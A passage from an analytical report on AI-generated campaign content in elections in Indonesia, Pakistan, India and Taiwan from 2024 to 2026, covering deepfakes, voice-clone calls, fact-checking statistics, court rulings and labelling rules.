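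In January 2024 Golkar, a party in Prabowo's coalition, released an AI-generated video of Suharto, the general who ruled Indonesia for 32 years and died in 2008. Golkar had been his regime's political organization, and Prabowo was once his son-in-law. In the video, Suharto introduces himself as the country's second president and urges people to vote for Golkar's candidates. CNN reported that it had passed 4.7 million views on X by the week of the election. That would be about 2% of the electorate if each view came from a different voter, but the count excludes other platforms, television reports and messaging apps. Parties in India have also used AI to recreate dead leaders.

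In the same month, a recording circulated in which a voice that sounded like Surya Paloh's scolded the rival candidate Anies Baswedan. Paloh chaired a party that backed Anies. Anies's campaign said the recording was an AI fake, but this was hard to prove because the recording, like the Slovak one, was presented as a private conversation. Nobody has established who made it.

The available research cannot show how far the recording spread through private messages. For *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp*, Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues (2024) persuaded 74 Indonesian university students to donate messages that WhatsApp had marked as "forwarded many times". About 30% of the 177 messages contained misinformation, and group members hardly ever corrected it. But the team collected the messages between March and July 2024, after the election, and the volunteers were students from Java,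 mostly women. The findings are a reason to take private forwarding seriously, but they do not measure what voters received in January.

### What is known about voters' reactions

Prabowo won 58.6% of the vote in the first round, about 14 million more votes than he needed to avoid a runoff. The last polls had already put him slightly above 50%. He also had the tacit support of a very popular president, whose son was his running mate, so the cartoon was one of several differences from his earlier campaigns. Golkar rose from 12.3% in the 2019 legislative election to 15.3%, but it also benefited from being on the winning side, and no one has compared people who saw the Suharto video with people who did not.

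View counts can be used to estimate the largest possible effect in Slovakia, but they are less useful for the cartoon because billboards and T-shirts have no view count. Most Indonesians probably saw the image many times during the two-and-a-half-month campaign, but whether it changed anyone's opinion is an open question.

The most relevant survey comes from the pollster Indikator, which published it five days before the vote. The communication researcher Kunto Adi Wibowo presented its figures as an expert witness in the Indonesian Constitutional Court case recorded in *Putusan Nomor 166/PUU-XXI/2023*. He reported that 53.5% of voters gave the candidate's image as their reason for choosing him. The categories in that total are all personal qualities, and none concerns pictures. The most common were being firm or authoritative (14.6%) and caring about ordinary people (13.3%). Only 2.6% mentioned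 being kind, friendly or polite, the quality closest to what the cartoon conveyed. The figures combine supporters of all three candidates, so they do not show why people chose Prabowo. They give no sign that cuteness was a common reason for supporting any candidate, though few people would tell an interviewer that a cartoon had decided their vote.

Kunto also described focus groups on Java in which voters took the number and size of a candidate's banners as a sign of wealth, and reasoned that a rich politician would not need to steal. This suggests that the number of banners influenced them as well as the face on them. He also pointed to the comedian Komeng, who appeared on the ballot paper with a silly expression among rows of formal portraits. Kunto believed that this joke, made without AI, won Komeng many votes for a seat in the upper house.

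The plaintiff relied on older evidence, a 1987 publication by the American researchers Shawn Rosenberg and Patrick McCafferty, who showed people different photographs of the same candidates. In one study, 104 students received comparable information about the candidates, and changing the photographs significantly affected whom they preferred. This supports the general claim that a flattering picture can win votes, but it does not show that an AI-made picture works better than a good photographer's, or that people respond to an obvious cartoon as they do to a portrait.

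### The election bodies and the Constitutional Court

Indonesia's General Elections Commission (KPU), which runs elections, and its supervisory agency Bawaslu, which investigates violations, both told the Constitutional Court that they could only apply the law as it stood. The election law defines campaigning as persuading voters by offering a vision, mission, programme "and/or" *citra diri* (self-image), without defining that last term. The KPU's campaign regulation reduced it to a ballot number and a photograph or picture. Bawaslu reported that by 6 February 2024, eight days before the vote, it had handled no suspected violations involving a candidate's self-image and AI or digital manipulation, though it had received 124 reports and made 77 findings of its own on other matters. No rule prohibited such images, so Bawaslu had almost nothing to investigate.

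Gugum Ridho Putra, a lawyer who works on constitutional and election cases, sued as a registered voter on 27 November 2023, the day before the campaign officially began. According to the Court's report *AI-Enhanced 'Personal Image' Pictures Violate Principles of 'Confidential' and 'Honest'* (2025), he argued that candidates could polish their images without limit and so mislead voters. He asked the judges to ban digital or AI manipulation of candidates' pictures, voices and videos in campaigns, or at least to require a clearly readable notice. He also asked them to stop senior officials from campaigning for their relatives, at a time when the president's son was a candidate, but they refused.

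The nine judges announced their decision on 2 January 2025, almost eleven months after the presidential election, and recorded no dissent. According to the Court's *Summary of Decision for Case Number 166/PUU-XXI/2023* (2025), they held that the term "self-image" is constitutional only if it means "original and most recent photos/images" of election participants that have not been "excessively edited/manipulated" with the help of AI. They reasoned that voters have a constitutional right to truthful information, and that false images damage both voters' individual decisions and the quality of democracy.

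Much of this reasoning came from Kunto's testimony, including the idea that a manipulated picture increases a candidate's "brand equity". But Kunto had recommended labelling, which he called a middle way that would let candidates keep using AI while warning voters. He acknowledged that corrections have only a weak effect on what people believe. The judges banned only excessive AI alteration, without saying when alteration becomes excessive, and did not require labels.

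Kunto cited Indonesia's advertising code, which permits exaggeration so obvious that nobody could misunderstand it, as in a caricature, but not exaggeration that alters the product's real appearance. He placed the AI images from the 2024 presidential campaign in the prohibited category because they changed the candidates' faces and proportions. A lawyer for Prabowo could cite the same code to argue that everyone recognizes his campaign image as a cartoon. The order's wording supports both sides, because a cartoon is not an "original" photograph but also deceives nobody about what the candidate looks like.

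Most of the other synthetic content from the 2024 campaign would remain outside the order, as the table shows.

| Content | Would the 2025 wording cover it? |
|---|---|
| Cartoon of Prabowo | Possibly, depending on whether an obvious drawing counts as excessive manipulation |
| Supporters' pictures with the candidates | Unclear, because the duty falls on election participants |
| AI-generated children in an advertisement | No, they are not candidates |
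| Video of Suharto | No, he was not a candidate |
| Audio of Anies and Surya Paloh | No, the order does not cover sound, and the maker is unknown |

Enforcement is also a problem because the judges changed a definition without attaching a penalty to it. They declined Gugum's request to add the restriction to the law's list of permitted campaign materials, saying this would amount to writing a new rule, and suggested that lawmakers consider it when they revised the election law. Read literally, the new definition could even help a candidate who breaks it. If only an original photograph counts as "self-image", a campaign might argue that distributing a heavily altered one is not campaigning and so escapes the campaign rules. In an earlier ruling, the same court had defended the term "self-image" because it stopped parties from campaigning under another name. The judges clearly meant to impose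 a duty, but a future case may have to confirm it.

No published decision by the KPU or Bawaslu appears to have applied the new wording. Indonesia has had few occasions to do so, since the next general election is not due until 2029. Parliament had not added rules on AI to the election law by late 2025. An expert quoted by Antara, the state news agency, welcomed the ruling, saying that voters with little interest in politics often decide by a candidate's face. Remotivi, an Indonesian media research organisation, held discussions with people involved in regulating campaigns. It reported that several agencies share responsibility for online campaigning under inconsistent rules, and that they cannot act on many activities because no law explicitly covers them. The participants wanted parliament to widen the legal definition of a campaign, whereas the Constitutional Court had narrowed one part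 of it.

### A voice for the silenced, or a way around the rules

Ilyas, the PTI social media chief, defended the cloned speech as an obvious step for a party whose leader could no longer appear at rallies. On this view, a voice clone serves the same purpose as a smuggled letter read aloud by a colleague, but with more of the leader's presence. The party had Khan's notes, labelled the voice and broadcast the speech on its own channels, so critics knew whom to hold responsible. The same defence applies to a leader who is ill, in exile or unable to speak a region's language. In Brazil, supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro have likewise used an avatar of him.

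The defence is weaker when the leader has less control over the words. Khan could send notes and, through his lawyers, object to a speech he disliked. Golkar chose Suharto's words 16 years after his death, and voters heard the former ruler endorse candidates he had never met. People who knew the video was synthetic could still respond to the authority of his face and voice, so a label would not have removed the main objection to it.

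Critics of the Indonesian campaign say its open use of AI laundered Prabowo's record as a general, replacing it with a pleasant cartoon character without needing to state anything false that a fact-checker could correct. Campaigns have long commissioned flattering portraits, however, and a human illustrator could have drawn the same cartoon. AI let supporters generate their own versions cheaply, but presenting him as cuddly was ordinary political marketing.

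The synthetic children are a stronger example of bypassing campaign law. The ban on involving non-voters presumably protects children from political exploitation and stops candidates from using them to win sympathy. AI-generated children let a candidate win sympathy without exploiting real children. Whether the advertisement was acceptable therefore depends on which purpose the law serves, and legislators had no reason to specify this when they wrote it before 2018.

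Khan's speeches also let him campaign after the state had jailed him and stopped his party's rallies. People who believe that Pakistan's courts jailed him for political reasons will see the clone as a legitimate answer to censorship, while those who consider his imprisonment lawful may see a prisoner evading the terms of his detention. A rule aimed only at the technique, such as a ban on synthetic voices in campaigns, would block both Khan's speeches and a party's revival of Suharto. A rule requiring the speaker's consent would treat the two cases differently, but an electoral authority would need a way to confirm the consent of a man in prison.

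## India, 2024 to 2026: consented clones, mass calls and what WhatsApp samples showed

Parties in Pakistan and Indonesia cloned or redrew a few famous leaders. Indian parties could order the same kind of work for local candidates from small firms that sold cloned voices, dubbed speeches and personalised videos. India's general election ran in seven phases from 19 April to 1 June 2024, with about 969 million registered voters. Prime Minister Narendra Modi and his Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) sought a third term against an alliance led by the Indian National Congress. Researchers searched donated WhatsApp messages for AI-made items, which provided a rare measurement of what circulated in private chats.

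### The firms and their clients

Divyendra Singh Jadoun, a 31-year-old from the small town of Pushkar in Rajasthan, ran the best known of these firms. He taught himself to code during the pandemic lockdown and built a following on Instagram as "The Indian Deepfaker". By May 2024 his company, Polymath Synthetic Media Solutions, had nine people. In *The Era of AI-Generated Election Campaigning is Underway in India* (Shukla, 2024), he said that a face-swap video used to take him seven days, and that he could now make one from a single photograph in under three minutes, at a production cost of less than $5.

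Shukla cites an estimate that parties would spend over $50 million on AI-generated campaign material. The Center for Media Studies, an Indian non-profit that tracks election costs, forecast that the whole election would cost $16 billion. If both forecasts were right, AI-generated material would have accounted for about 0.3% of the spending.

*India's Experiments With AI in the 2024 Elections* (Gupta and Mathews, 2024) describes an AI expert whom politicians asked for fake audio of opponents making gaffes and for explicit images with opponents' faces added. Some also wanted fake videos of their own candidates so that they could dismiss damaging real footage as fake too, a benefit known as the liar's dividend. The expert says he declined. In Open Magazine's *Living Dangerously with Deepfakes*, Jadoun says he refuses unethical requests, many of them from Indian political clients, but accepts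 harmless work from parties' public relations agencies. He told BOOM, an Indian fact-checking organisation, that he stopped taking political projects after the second phase of voting because of what parties were asking for. These are sellers' accounts of their own conduct, and a firm that accepted such work would have little reason to tell a journalist.

### Calls in a politician's voice

To make personalised calls, a firm clones the politician's voice and writes a script with gaps for details such as the voter's name. Software fills the gaps from a contact list, generates a recording for each person and dials the numbers. BJP volunteers in Rajasthan received WhatsApp videos in which a party leader greeted each of them by name, with his lips matched to the cloned words. A newer product can hold a conversation by transcribing what the voter says, composing a reply and speaking it in the politician's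 voice. Jadoun showed Shukla a sample of such a call and told her that these agents were "a hundred times more dangerous than deepfakes".

A widely repeated claim is that Indian voters received more than 50 million AI voice-clone calls. The figure comes from a May 2024 *WIRED* article, archived in the AI Incident Database, which attributes it to one of India's largest business messaging operators. The operator was well placed to know the traffic, but it also benefits when the market looks large. *WIRED*'s wording does not make clear whether the operator counted its own calls or estimated the industry's total, and there is no published audit of the number.

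The figure of 50 million calls covers the two months before voting began, so it omits the campaign's busiest weeks. If each call had gone to a different voter, the calls would have covered about 5% of the electorate. They probably reached fewer people, because many do not answer unknown numbers, others hang up, and a party may call the same supporter several times. The figure also does not show how many recordings told the listener that the voice was synthetic. The United States had recently outlawed AI voices in unsolicited calls, while *WIRED* described them as a $60 million business opportunity in India. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a call in a cloned voice wins more votes than an ordinary recorded one.

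### Translated speeches and dead leaders

India has 22 official languages and thousands of dialects, and most national politicians speak only a few of them. Modi used Bhashini, a government translation tool, to turn a Hindi speech into Tamil in real time. Muonium AI, a start-up that first experimented for the south Indian film industry, produced a sample of Modi's monthly radio programme in regional languages. Demand continued in the 2025 state election in Bihar, where a supplier quoted in Briefly's *Cheap and powerful AI campaigns target voters in India* called voice cloning in local dialects "the most demanded product". Suppliers have an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible in a state with nearly 75 million voters and several regional languages.

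Senthil Nayagam, Muonium AI's founder, also made the best-known video of a dead Indian politician. M. Karunanidhi, a former chief minister of Tamil Nadu, died in 2018. In January 2024 his AI likeness appeared at his party's youth conference and then at a friend's book launch, in his usual yellow scarf and dark glasses. Nayagam told Shukla that the film industry had commissioned the book-launch video for a private event and that it then "became viral and political". A month later the rival party posted a minute-long clip in which the voice of J. Jayalalithaa, its former leader, who died in 2016, asked voters to support her successor. The free-expression magazine Index on Censorship reported a video in which the dead politician Vasanthakumar backed his son, and a BJP montage that praised Modi in the synthesised voice of the late singer Mahendra Kapoor.

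As with Suharto in Indonesia, the party used the authority of someone who could not agree to the words. A party or a family can give permission, but they usually stand to gain. The clone of another singer, S. P. Balasubrahmanyam, which Nayagam had worked on before the election, led to a legal dispute. Gupta and Mathews extend the objection to a living man, the ageing communist leader Buddhadeb Bhattacharya, whose party used AI to help him address voters. His case is closer to Imran Khan's, because the party could have asked him.

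### The forgeries of 2024

In April 2024 videos appeared to show the film stars Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh criticising Modi and endorsing Congress. Singh's video paired altered footage of him with a cloned voice complaining about unemployment and inflation. Both men went to the police. According to Digital Narratives, a site hosted by the Chinese University of Hong Kong, the videos had by then drawn millions of views on Facebook, X, Instagram and WhatsApp. WhatsApp publishes no view counts, so part of that total must be guesswork. Gupta and Mathews found no official update on either complaint by late September.

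While people were still voting, another clip used a clone of the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi's voice to show him being sworn in as prime minister. Other synthetic videos were jokes. Congress put Modi's face on a singer in a music video and labelled him a thief. After a video of Modi dancing to a rap song went viral, he thanked AI for improving his dancing.

The forged videos of the actors targeted the BJP, which lost its outright majority and then governed with allies. The videos may have contributed to that loss, but so may the opposition's campaign, which concentrated on jobs and prices. Voters appear not to have been surveyed on whether they had seen the videos and believed them.

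Fact-checkers had prepared for more AI-generated content. In March 2024 the Misinformation Combat Alliance, a group of Indian fact-checkers and media companies, opened the Deepfakes Analysis Unit with seed funding from Meta, the owner of WhatsApp. Anyone could send a suspicious clip to its WhatsApp tipline. The unit judged whether AI had made or altered the clip, its partners, 12 media organisations working in several languages, checked whether the claim was true, and the user received both assessments. In its account of the election, published by the World Economic Forum (2024), the unit reported seeing fewer deepfakes than videos with synthetic audio tracks, along with many cheapfakes. The unit's reports also led the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs to ban several users who had spread misinformation.

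The unit checks clips with detection software and by watching and listening to them. When BOOM later asked it about clips of two news presenters, Palki Sharma and Shiv Aroor, the unit ran them through several detectors and also pointed to repeated upper-body movements, unnatural blinking and a distorted face. For a clip of the journalist Ravish Kumar, BOOM checked his original broadcast, found that he had not made the disputed claim and concluded that somebody had added it with a voice clone. Such a comparison works when somebody has altered a public recording, but it would not have helped with the Slovak audio, which had no original.

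### What donated WhatsApp messages showed

Kiran Garimella of Rutgers University and the political scientist Simon Chauchard collected roughly two million WhatsApp messages donated by about 500 users in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state. They examined 1,858 items, excluding text and audio, that WhatsApp had marked "forwarded many times", a tag for messages at least five forwards away from the original sender. Fewer than two dozen, or about 1%, contained AI-generated content.

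An earlier draft by Garimella, in *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, drew on about 400 users. He checked more than 2,000 viral items from August to October 2023 by hand and recognised fewer than a dozen as AI-made. They included images of a futuristic railway station that people passed off as the new one in the temple city of Ayodhya, a muscular monk voicing hatred of Muslims, erotic clips and inspirational videos. Garimella argues that the BJP gains little from cheaper production because it already has people to make content and a vast network of WhatsApp groups to spread it. AI might do more for a new party without such a network.

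The draft covers the months before the campaign. Interaksyon's *'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election lies in India* reported that during the voting, Garimella still estimated that "maybe 1%" of the content his team had seen was AI-generated. The sample could not capture the calls and personalised videos that Jadoun and his competitors sold, because calls never enter a WhatsApp sample and a video that greets one volunteer by name is unlikely to be widely forwarded. People checking by eye also miss realistic fakes, and a voice clone laid over genuine footage is among the hardest to notice. The estimate is best read as the share of widely forwarded pictures and videos that careful viewers could recognise as AI-made.

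Gupta and Mathews attribute the low figure partly to AI models' poor handling of the local languages in which most misinformation in India spreads. That explanation fits written text better than audio, because firms were already dubbing speeches into regional languages.

In *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models*, Nemani and Garimella used a much larger collection, 5.5 million messages from April to September 2024, donated by 3,127 people at about 100 locations in Uttar Pradesh. They did not count AI-made content. About 1% of the messages carried the "forwarded many times" tag, which is unrelated to the finding that 1% of viral items were made with AI.

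Their data help to show how much Garimella and Chauchard's exclusions left out. Around 65% of political messages were images or videos, and political videos were about nine times as likely as political texts to carry the tag. Excluding text therefore removes a smaller share of viral items than of all messages. Neither analysis covered voice notes.

Software cannot easily extend the count to all 55,936 viral messages in the larger collection. The models that Nemani and Garimella tested recognised political content fairly well, but their F1 score for misleading claims was only 0.26, or 0.54 after correcting for how rare such claims are. Even the local people who labelled the messages often disagreed about which were misleading.

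### One per cent and one in five

AI content makes up a much larger share of what fact-checkers review. In *BOOM Annual Report 2025*, Chowdhury (2026) counted 219 AI-generated items among the 1,067 fact-checks BOOM published in 2025, or 20.5%. Project Shakti, a Google-backed fact-checking effort for the 2024 election, found that 2% of the stories it reviewed concerned deepfakes or other AI content.

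| Count | What it covers | AI-made share |
|---|---|---|
| Garimella and Chauchard | 1,858 viral WhatsApp images and videos from Uttar Pradesh | About 1% |
| Project Shakti | Election stories it reviewed in 2024 | 2% |
| BOOM, 2024 | All its fact-checks | 8.35% (108 items) |
| BOOM, 2025 | All its fact-checks | 20.5% (219 items) |
| BOOM, Bihar election 2025 | 77 fact-checks | 12% (9 items), counting only deepfakes of politicians |

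The WhatsApp sample contains whatever people forwarded, including greetings, prayers and genuine news. BOOM's files contain claims that its staff thought worth checking, most of which were false. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 viral messages include 500 false claims and 100 AI-made items, 40 of which are among the false claims. A researcher sampling all the messages would find that about 1% were AI-made, while a fact-checker examining only the false claims would find 8%, close to BOOM's share for 2024.

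In the same example, AI's share of the false claims a fact-checker identifies can rise steeply while its share of all messages stays low. If the other 460 false claims stayed unchanged, false AI-made items would have to rise from 40 to about 119 to make up 20.5% of the false claims. AI-made items of all kinds would then make up just under 2% of the messages. If the harmless AI-made items also tripled, the share would be about 3%.

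The WhatsApp studies cannot show a trend, because nobody has repeated the count with the same method. Among BOOM's own fact-checks, AI cases rose only from 97 in 2023 to 108 in 2024, the year of the general election, then roughly doubled to 219 in 2025. AI cases also made up a larger share of its checks in 2025, partly because it published fewer checks in total. The 108 cases in 2024 were 8.35% of its checks, which implies a total of nearly 1,300. If BOOM had published as many in 2025, the 219 cases would have made up about 17%.

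The content of the new cases is also a reason for caution. Chowdhury classes 78 of them as "AI slop", mass-produced filler made to attract clicks, such as Lionel Messi at a Hindu festival or a fake tiger attack. Another 45 used deepfakes of prominent Indians, including 22 that targeted military leaders. Many of the 45 came after India's military action against Pakistan in May 2025. Without these two groups, 96 cases remain, fewer than the 2024 total, though that total probably included slop as well. BOOM's choices of what to check, and better help from the Deepfakes Analysis Unit in confirming suspected AI content, may also have raised the count.

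The figures support the claim that AI became much more common in the falsehoods BOOM examined. That is narrower than Chowdhury's conclusion that synthetic media has become "a primary instrument of influence". In the Bihar election, 16 checks were of false stories about stolen votes and nine were of deepfakes of politicians. Alt News, a smaller Indian fact-checking organisation, counted 39 AI-generated videos or images in 2025, compared with BOOM's 219. Ten of the 39 were in a group that included political parties.

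### What the makers told researchers

The interviews in *Generative Propaganda* help explain why forgeries were scarcer than expected in 2024. Daepp and colleagues interviewed 35 people in Taiwan around its January 2024 election and 37 in India just after the results, in 55 sessions totaling 64 hours. In Taiwan they spoke only to people who track or counter manipulation, but in India they also recruited influencers, consultants and founders of AI firms. They paid the Indian interviewees $100 to $400. One researcher coded all the transcripts for common themes.

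Their taxonomy combines the distinction between obvious and hidden AI with a second one, whether the portrait of the politician is flattering or hostile.

| | AI obvious | AI hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | "Soft fake": Modi in religious imagery, or a candidate's cloned voice singing | "Auth fake": a candidate's authorised festival greetings in a cloned voice |
| Hostile | "Deep roast": two opposition leaders' faces on film characters who bewail their failures | "Deepfake": a speech altered to add controversial statements |

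The table omits three further uses because they need no likeness of a candidate: reworded mass posting, called AIPasta; slop; and "precision propaganda", which tailors a message to a narrow audience. One Indian consultant could assemble stock footage into videos that matched the viewers' caste and occupation. Another consultant, a north Indian, had local staff send him ChatGPT translations so that he could work in regions whose languages he did not speak.

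Daepp and colleagues argue that the word "deepfake" led fact-checkers and officials to prepare for forgeries and overlook most of what campaigns did with AI. Trackers and newsrooms trained people to spot forgeries, but detection was not needed for AI-generated persuasion that nobody mistook for a real recording.

The interviews are good evidence of the variety of uses but weaker evidence of their proportions. They don't measure how many videos of each kind were made, and people who made anonymous forgeries would be unlikely to accept an invitation from researchers. The founders who took part had reasons to present their trade as honest. Nobody interviewed the makers in Taiwan, so the claim that creators sought to persuade rather than deceive rests on the interviews in India.

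The definitions also make deception look smaller. The use of AI in an "auth fake" is hidden by definition, and a voter who thinks a politician has personally phoned her is mistaken about something that matters to her, even if the politician approved every word. Many of the 50 million calls may be auth fakes. The clip of Gandhi taking the oath does not fit anywhere in the table because its use of AI was hidden and it showed him as the winner without his authorisation.

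Their explanation for the restraint, that Indian creators feared arrest and the loss of clients, is better supported. In late 2023, after a deepfake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna caused an outcry and Modi called for action, Jadoun stopped making such content for a time and thought his business was over. He later added visible watermarks. The influencer Balram Vishwakarma said he could not cheat because his industry was small and he would lose work. Fact-checkers saw less misuse of ElevenLabs once it charged about $1 a month, because payment linked each user to an identifiable account.

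None of this restrains anyone who uses a disposable account or operates from abroad. Daepp and colleagues expected deceptive deepfakes to appear mainly during brief periods of confusion, such as border clashes. BOOM's cluster of 45 deepfakes, many from the weeks after the fighting with Pakistan, fits this.

### Labels, three hours and enforcement

In March 2024, before the vote, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling platforms to get its explicit permission before offering "unreliable" AI models to Indian users, and to label synthetic media. Shukla notes that such an advisory has no statutory force. Gupta and Mathews link the advisory to an answer from Google's Gemini chatbot about whether Modi's policies were fascist, and report that the ministry withdrew it two weeks later over worries about innovation.

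The Election Commission of India then issued the country's first election rule on deepfakes in early May, with several phases of voting still to come. Parties had to remove any deepfake within three hours of receiving notice, but the commission did not make clear what counted as notice. It was responding to a video that misrepresented the views of Amit Shah, the home minister, on affirmative-action quotas. Shah accused the Congress chief minister of Telangana of altering the video with AI, and police arrested one person from Congress and one from another opposition party. Indian fact-checkers traced the clip to a genuine 2023 speech that somebody had cut, which made it a cheapfake rather than a deepfake.

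In January 2025 the commission asked parties to label synthetic campaign material. On 24 October 2025, two weeks before Bihar voted, it required the label to cover at least 10% of the visible area of an image or video, or the first 10% of an audio recording, and to name whoever was responsible. The commission also barred content that misrepresents a person's identity without consent, repeated the three-hour limit and told parties to keep records of their AI-generated material. A party could still phone voters in its candidate's cloned voice, but the call would have to begin with a spoken label, and only the party and the person who answers could easily tell whether it did.

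The government's own rules came in February 2026 and apply to platforms all year round. They cover "synthetically generated information", meaning audio, images or video that a computer creates or alters so that it could pass for a real person or event. They exempt routine editing and translation that don't change the substance. Large platforms must ask users to declare such content, use technical means to check the declarations and label the content clearly. Platforms have three hours, down from 36, to obey a removal order from a court or the government. The ministry dropped the 10% label size proposed in its draft. Because the definition depends on realism, it appears to leave out cartoon portraits. The commission's advisories ask parties to label a broader range of synthetic content.

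The clearest intervention in Bihar came before the official campaign began, when the Patna High Court ordered the removal of an AI-generated video. The state's Congress party had posted it in September 2025, and it showed Modi's late mother scolding him in a dream. Few viewers could have mistaken the scene for a recording, so it was a "deep roast" in Daepp and colleagues' terms, and the order did more to protect a family's dignity than to prevent voters from being deceived. The party had posted the video under its own name, which made it an easy target for a complaint.

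There appears to be no published decision in which the commission penalised a party in Bihar for leaving out a label. Its advisories carry no criminal penalty of their own, though it can reprimand parties or temporarily bar individuals from campaigning. Chowdhury's report lists nine deepfakes of politicians from the Bihar election, including ones of Nitish Kumar, the state's chief minister, and Yogi Adityanath, the chief minister of Uttar Pradesh. It does not record whether anybody reported them under the three-hour rule or how long they stayed online.

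Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and the territory of Puducherry elected new assemblies in spring 2026, the first large round of state elections under both the commission's labelling requirements and the government's rules. To judge whether the rules worked there, researchers would need to sample campaign material from party accounts and count how much was synthetic and how much of that was labelled, because removal totals alone cannot show it.

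## Taiwan, 2024 to 2026: synthetic content attributed to a foreign state

Officials and researchers blame China for much of the documented synthetic content in Taiwan, whereas in India most of it came from parties, their suppliers and their supporters. China claims Taiwan as its territory and refuses to deal with the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which rejects the claim and has held the presidency since 2016. The largest opposition party, the Kuomintang (KMT), favours closer relations with Beijing. Taiwan elected a president and legislature on 13 January 2024, and mayors and county chiefs on 28 November 2026.

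### The Gou recordings and the AI presenters

Terry Gou, founder of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, ran for president as an independent until he withdrew in November 2023, and he endorsed nobody. Days before the vote, a letter circulated in which he appeared to back one of the remaining candidates. Fact-checkers debunked it, and his campaign called it fake and said it would take legal action. On election day, YouTube videos featured a voice like Gou's endorsing the same candidate.

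Microsoft's *Same targets, new playbooks* (2024) attributes the recordings to a network the company calls Storm-1376, better known as Spamouflage or Dragonbridge, which it describes as linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Microsoft's threat analysts said this was the first time they had seen a state actor use AI content to try to influence a foreign election. They judged the voice likely to be AI-generated because Gou had made no such statement. His denial is good evidence that the endorsement was false, but a human impersonator could also have faked it.

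The network had used AI news presenters, invented people who read out a script, since at least February 2023. They were made with CapCut, a video tool from the Chinese company ByteDance. In the best-known Taiwanese examples, presenters read from an e-book of lurid rumours about Tsai Ing-wen, the outgoing president. Microsoft refers only to videos about "Taiwanese officials", so its attribution may not cover every video of this type.

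Lai Ching-te, the DPP's candidate to succeed Tsai, was the main target. Storm-1376 promoted a series of AI-generated memes that counted down the days to removing his party from power, and some of them accused him of embezzling infrastructure funds. In other videos, which CyberScoop's *Chinese hackers turn to AI to meddle in elections* describes as AI-manipulated, a woman claimed that he had several mistresses and illegitimate children.

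Older methods were still more common, at least early in the campaign. The Taiwan FactCheck Center reported in *Seeing is not believing* (December 2023) that most false audiovisual material used photoshopped pictures or real videos taken out of context. It had found only a few probable deepfakes.

### How strong the attribution is

Microsoft did not publish the account data that would let outsiders check who posted the Gou recordings. It also gave no confidence level for that attribution, although in the same report it expressed "moderate confidence" that the Party ran certain accounts posing as Americans. Microsoft distinguished between spreading content and making it, reporting that Storm-1376 had amplified several of the AI items in the campaign and created content in at least two of the operations.

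Meta also linked the Spamouflage network to people associated with Chinese law enforcement when it removed thousands of the network's accounts in August 2023. In *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars*, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a Canberra think tank, identified at least two actors originating in China and judged that one was "likely linked" to Spamouflage.

Outsiders can check some of the clues. The anti-Lai memes used simplified Chinese characters, which mainland China uses and Taiwan does not. This suggests that the writer was from the mainland, but it doesn't show who employed the writer. One AI presenter appeared both in a campaign aimed at Taiwan and in videos blaming the United States and India for unrest in Myanmar. This is weak evidence that the same operation made both if CapCut offers that presenter to other customers.

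The Japan Times (2023) reported that Taiwan's Criminal Investigation Bureau considered one video almost certainly a deepfake, partly because the speaker's mouth was blurry and her voice unfamiliar. The bureau also thought Chinese agents might have made it, according to the report. Visual flaws can show that a video is fake, but they are weak evidence of where it came from.

China has long denied interfering in Taiwan's elections, according to *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. That general denial does not address the evidence about particular accounts. The evidence that Storm-1376 serves the Chinese state is fairly strong, but the case that it made any particular item depends mostly on trusting Microsoft.

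### What the operations achieved in 2024

Microsoft said YouTube acted on the Gou recordings before they reached a significant number of users, but gave no view count. The larger published figures do not measure exposure to synthetic content. *Taiwan voters face flood of pro-China disinformation*, an AFP report in the New Straits Times, mentions a Chinese hashtag mocking Lai that drew more than 8.5 million views. WFDD's *Fake social media accounts are targeting Taiwan's presidential election* reported that the analysis company Graphika had found over 800 fake Facebook accounts that reposted TikTok and YouTube videos about Taiwanese politics.

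Lai won with 40.1% of the vote, about 915,000 votes ahead of the KMT's Hou Yu-ih, so the operations did not achieve their most obvious aim, his defeat. But the DPP lost its legislative majority, and its share of the presidential vote fell from 57% in 2020. A strong third candidate and the party's eight years in government are likelier reasons for that fall than forged videos, but Lai's victory alone does not prove that the videos had no effect on his vote.

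Microsoft concluded that the effect of such content in swaying audiences "remains low" but warned that China's experiments might prove effective later (Taipei Times, 2024). ASPI judged the impact on the election's integrity to be minimal and credited Taiwan's civil society and, in part, its government. Both are expert assessments, and no published survey appears to have asked voters whether they had heard the Gou recordings or believed them.

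Preparation may have reduced belief in the forgeries, though nobody has measured by how much. In June 2023 a national security official warned that Beijing could fabricate videos to support false claims of electoral fraud, according to the Taipei Times (2023). The FactCheck Center published examples of deepfakes and cheapfakes less than three weeks before the vote. TikTok paid AFP and more than a dozen other fact-checking organisations to examine suspect videos, then removed some of those they found false and flagged others as misleading.

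### A removal law that nobody used

Taiwan's legislature amended its election laws in May 2023, expecting AI forgeries in the presidential race. *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works* (Lin, 2026) explains the procedure for local elections. A candidate who appears in a suspected deepfake asks the police for a forensic examination. If the police confirm that the recording is fake, the candidate can demand its removal, and the platform must comply within two days or face a fine from the Central Election Commission. The law requires candidates to send the commission a copy of every demand.

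By May 2026, three years after the amendment, the commission had received none. Lin blames the law's narrow scope. Only people who are running or planning to run, and those on either side of a recall vote, can use it. They must also wait for the official election notice, which usually comes 40 to 120 days before voting. A fabricated recording of the presidential candidate Ko Wen-je appeared in August 2023, before that period began.

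The Gou recordings also show that such a rule could do little against a late forgery. Gou had left the race, so he probably could not have requested an examination. On election day, a two-day deadline would not have helped even an eligible candidate. YouTube acted sooner, without an order.

The police must also be able to determine whether content is a deepfake. In 2023 a video appeared to show Cheng Wen-tsan, then vice premier, entering a hotel room with a woman, and the police could not conclusively establish that it was fake. The statute defines a deepfake as content that convincingly shows a person saying or doing something they did not say or do. It sets no objective standard for "convincingly", so the police must judge what is deception and what is satire.

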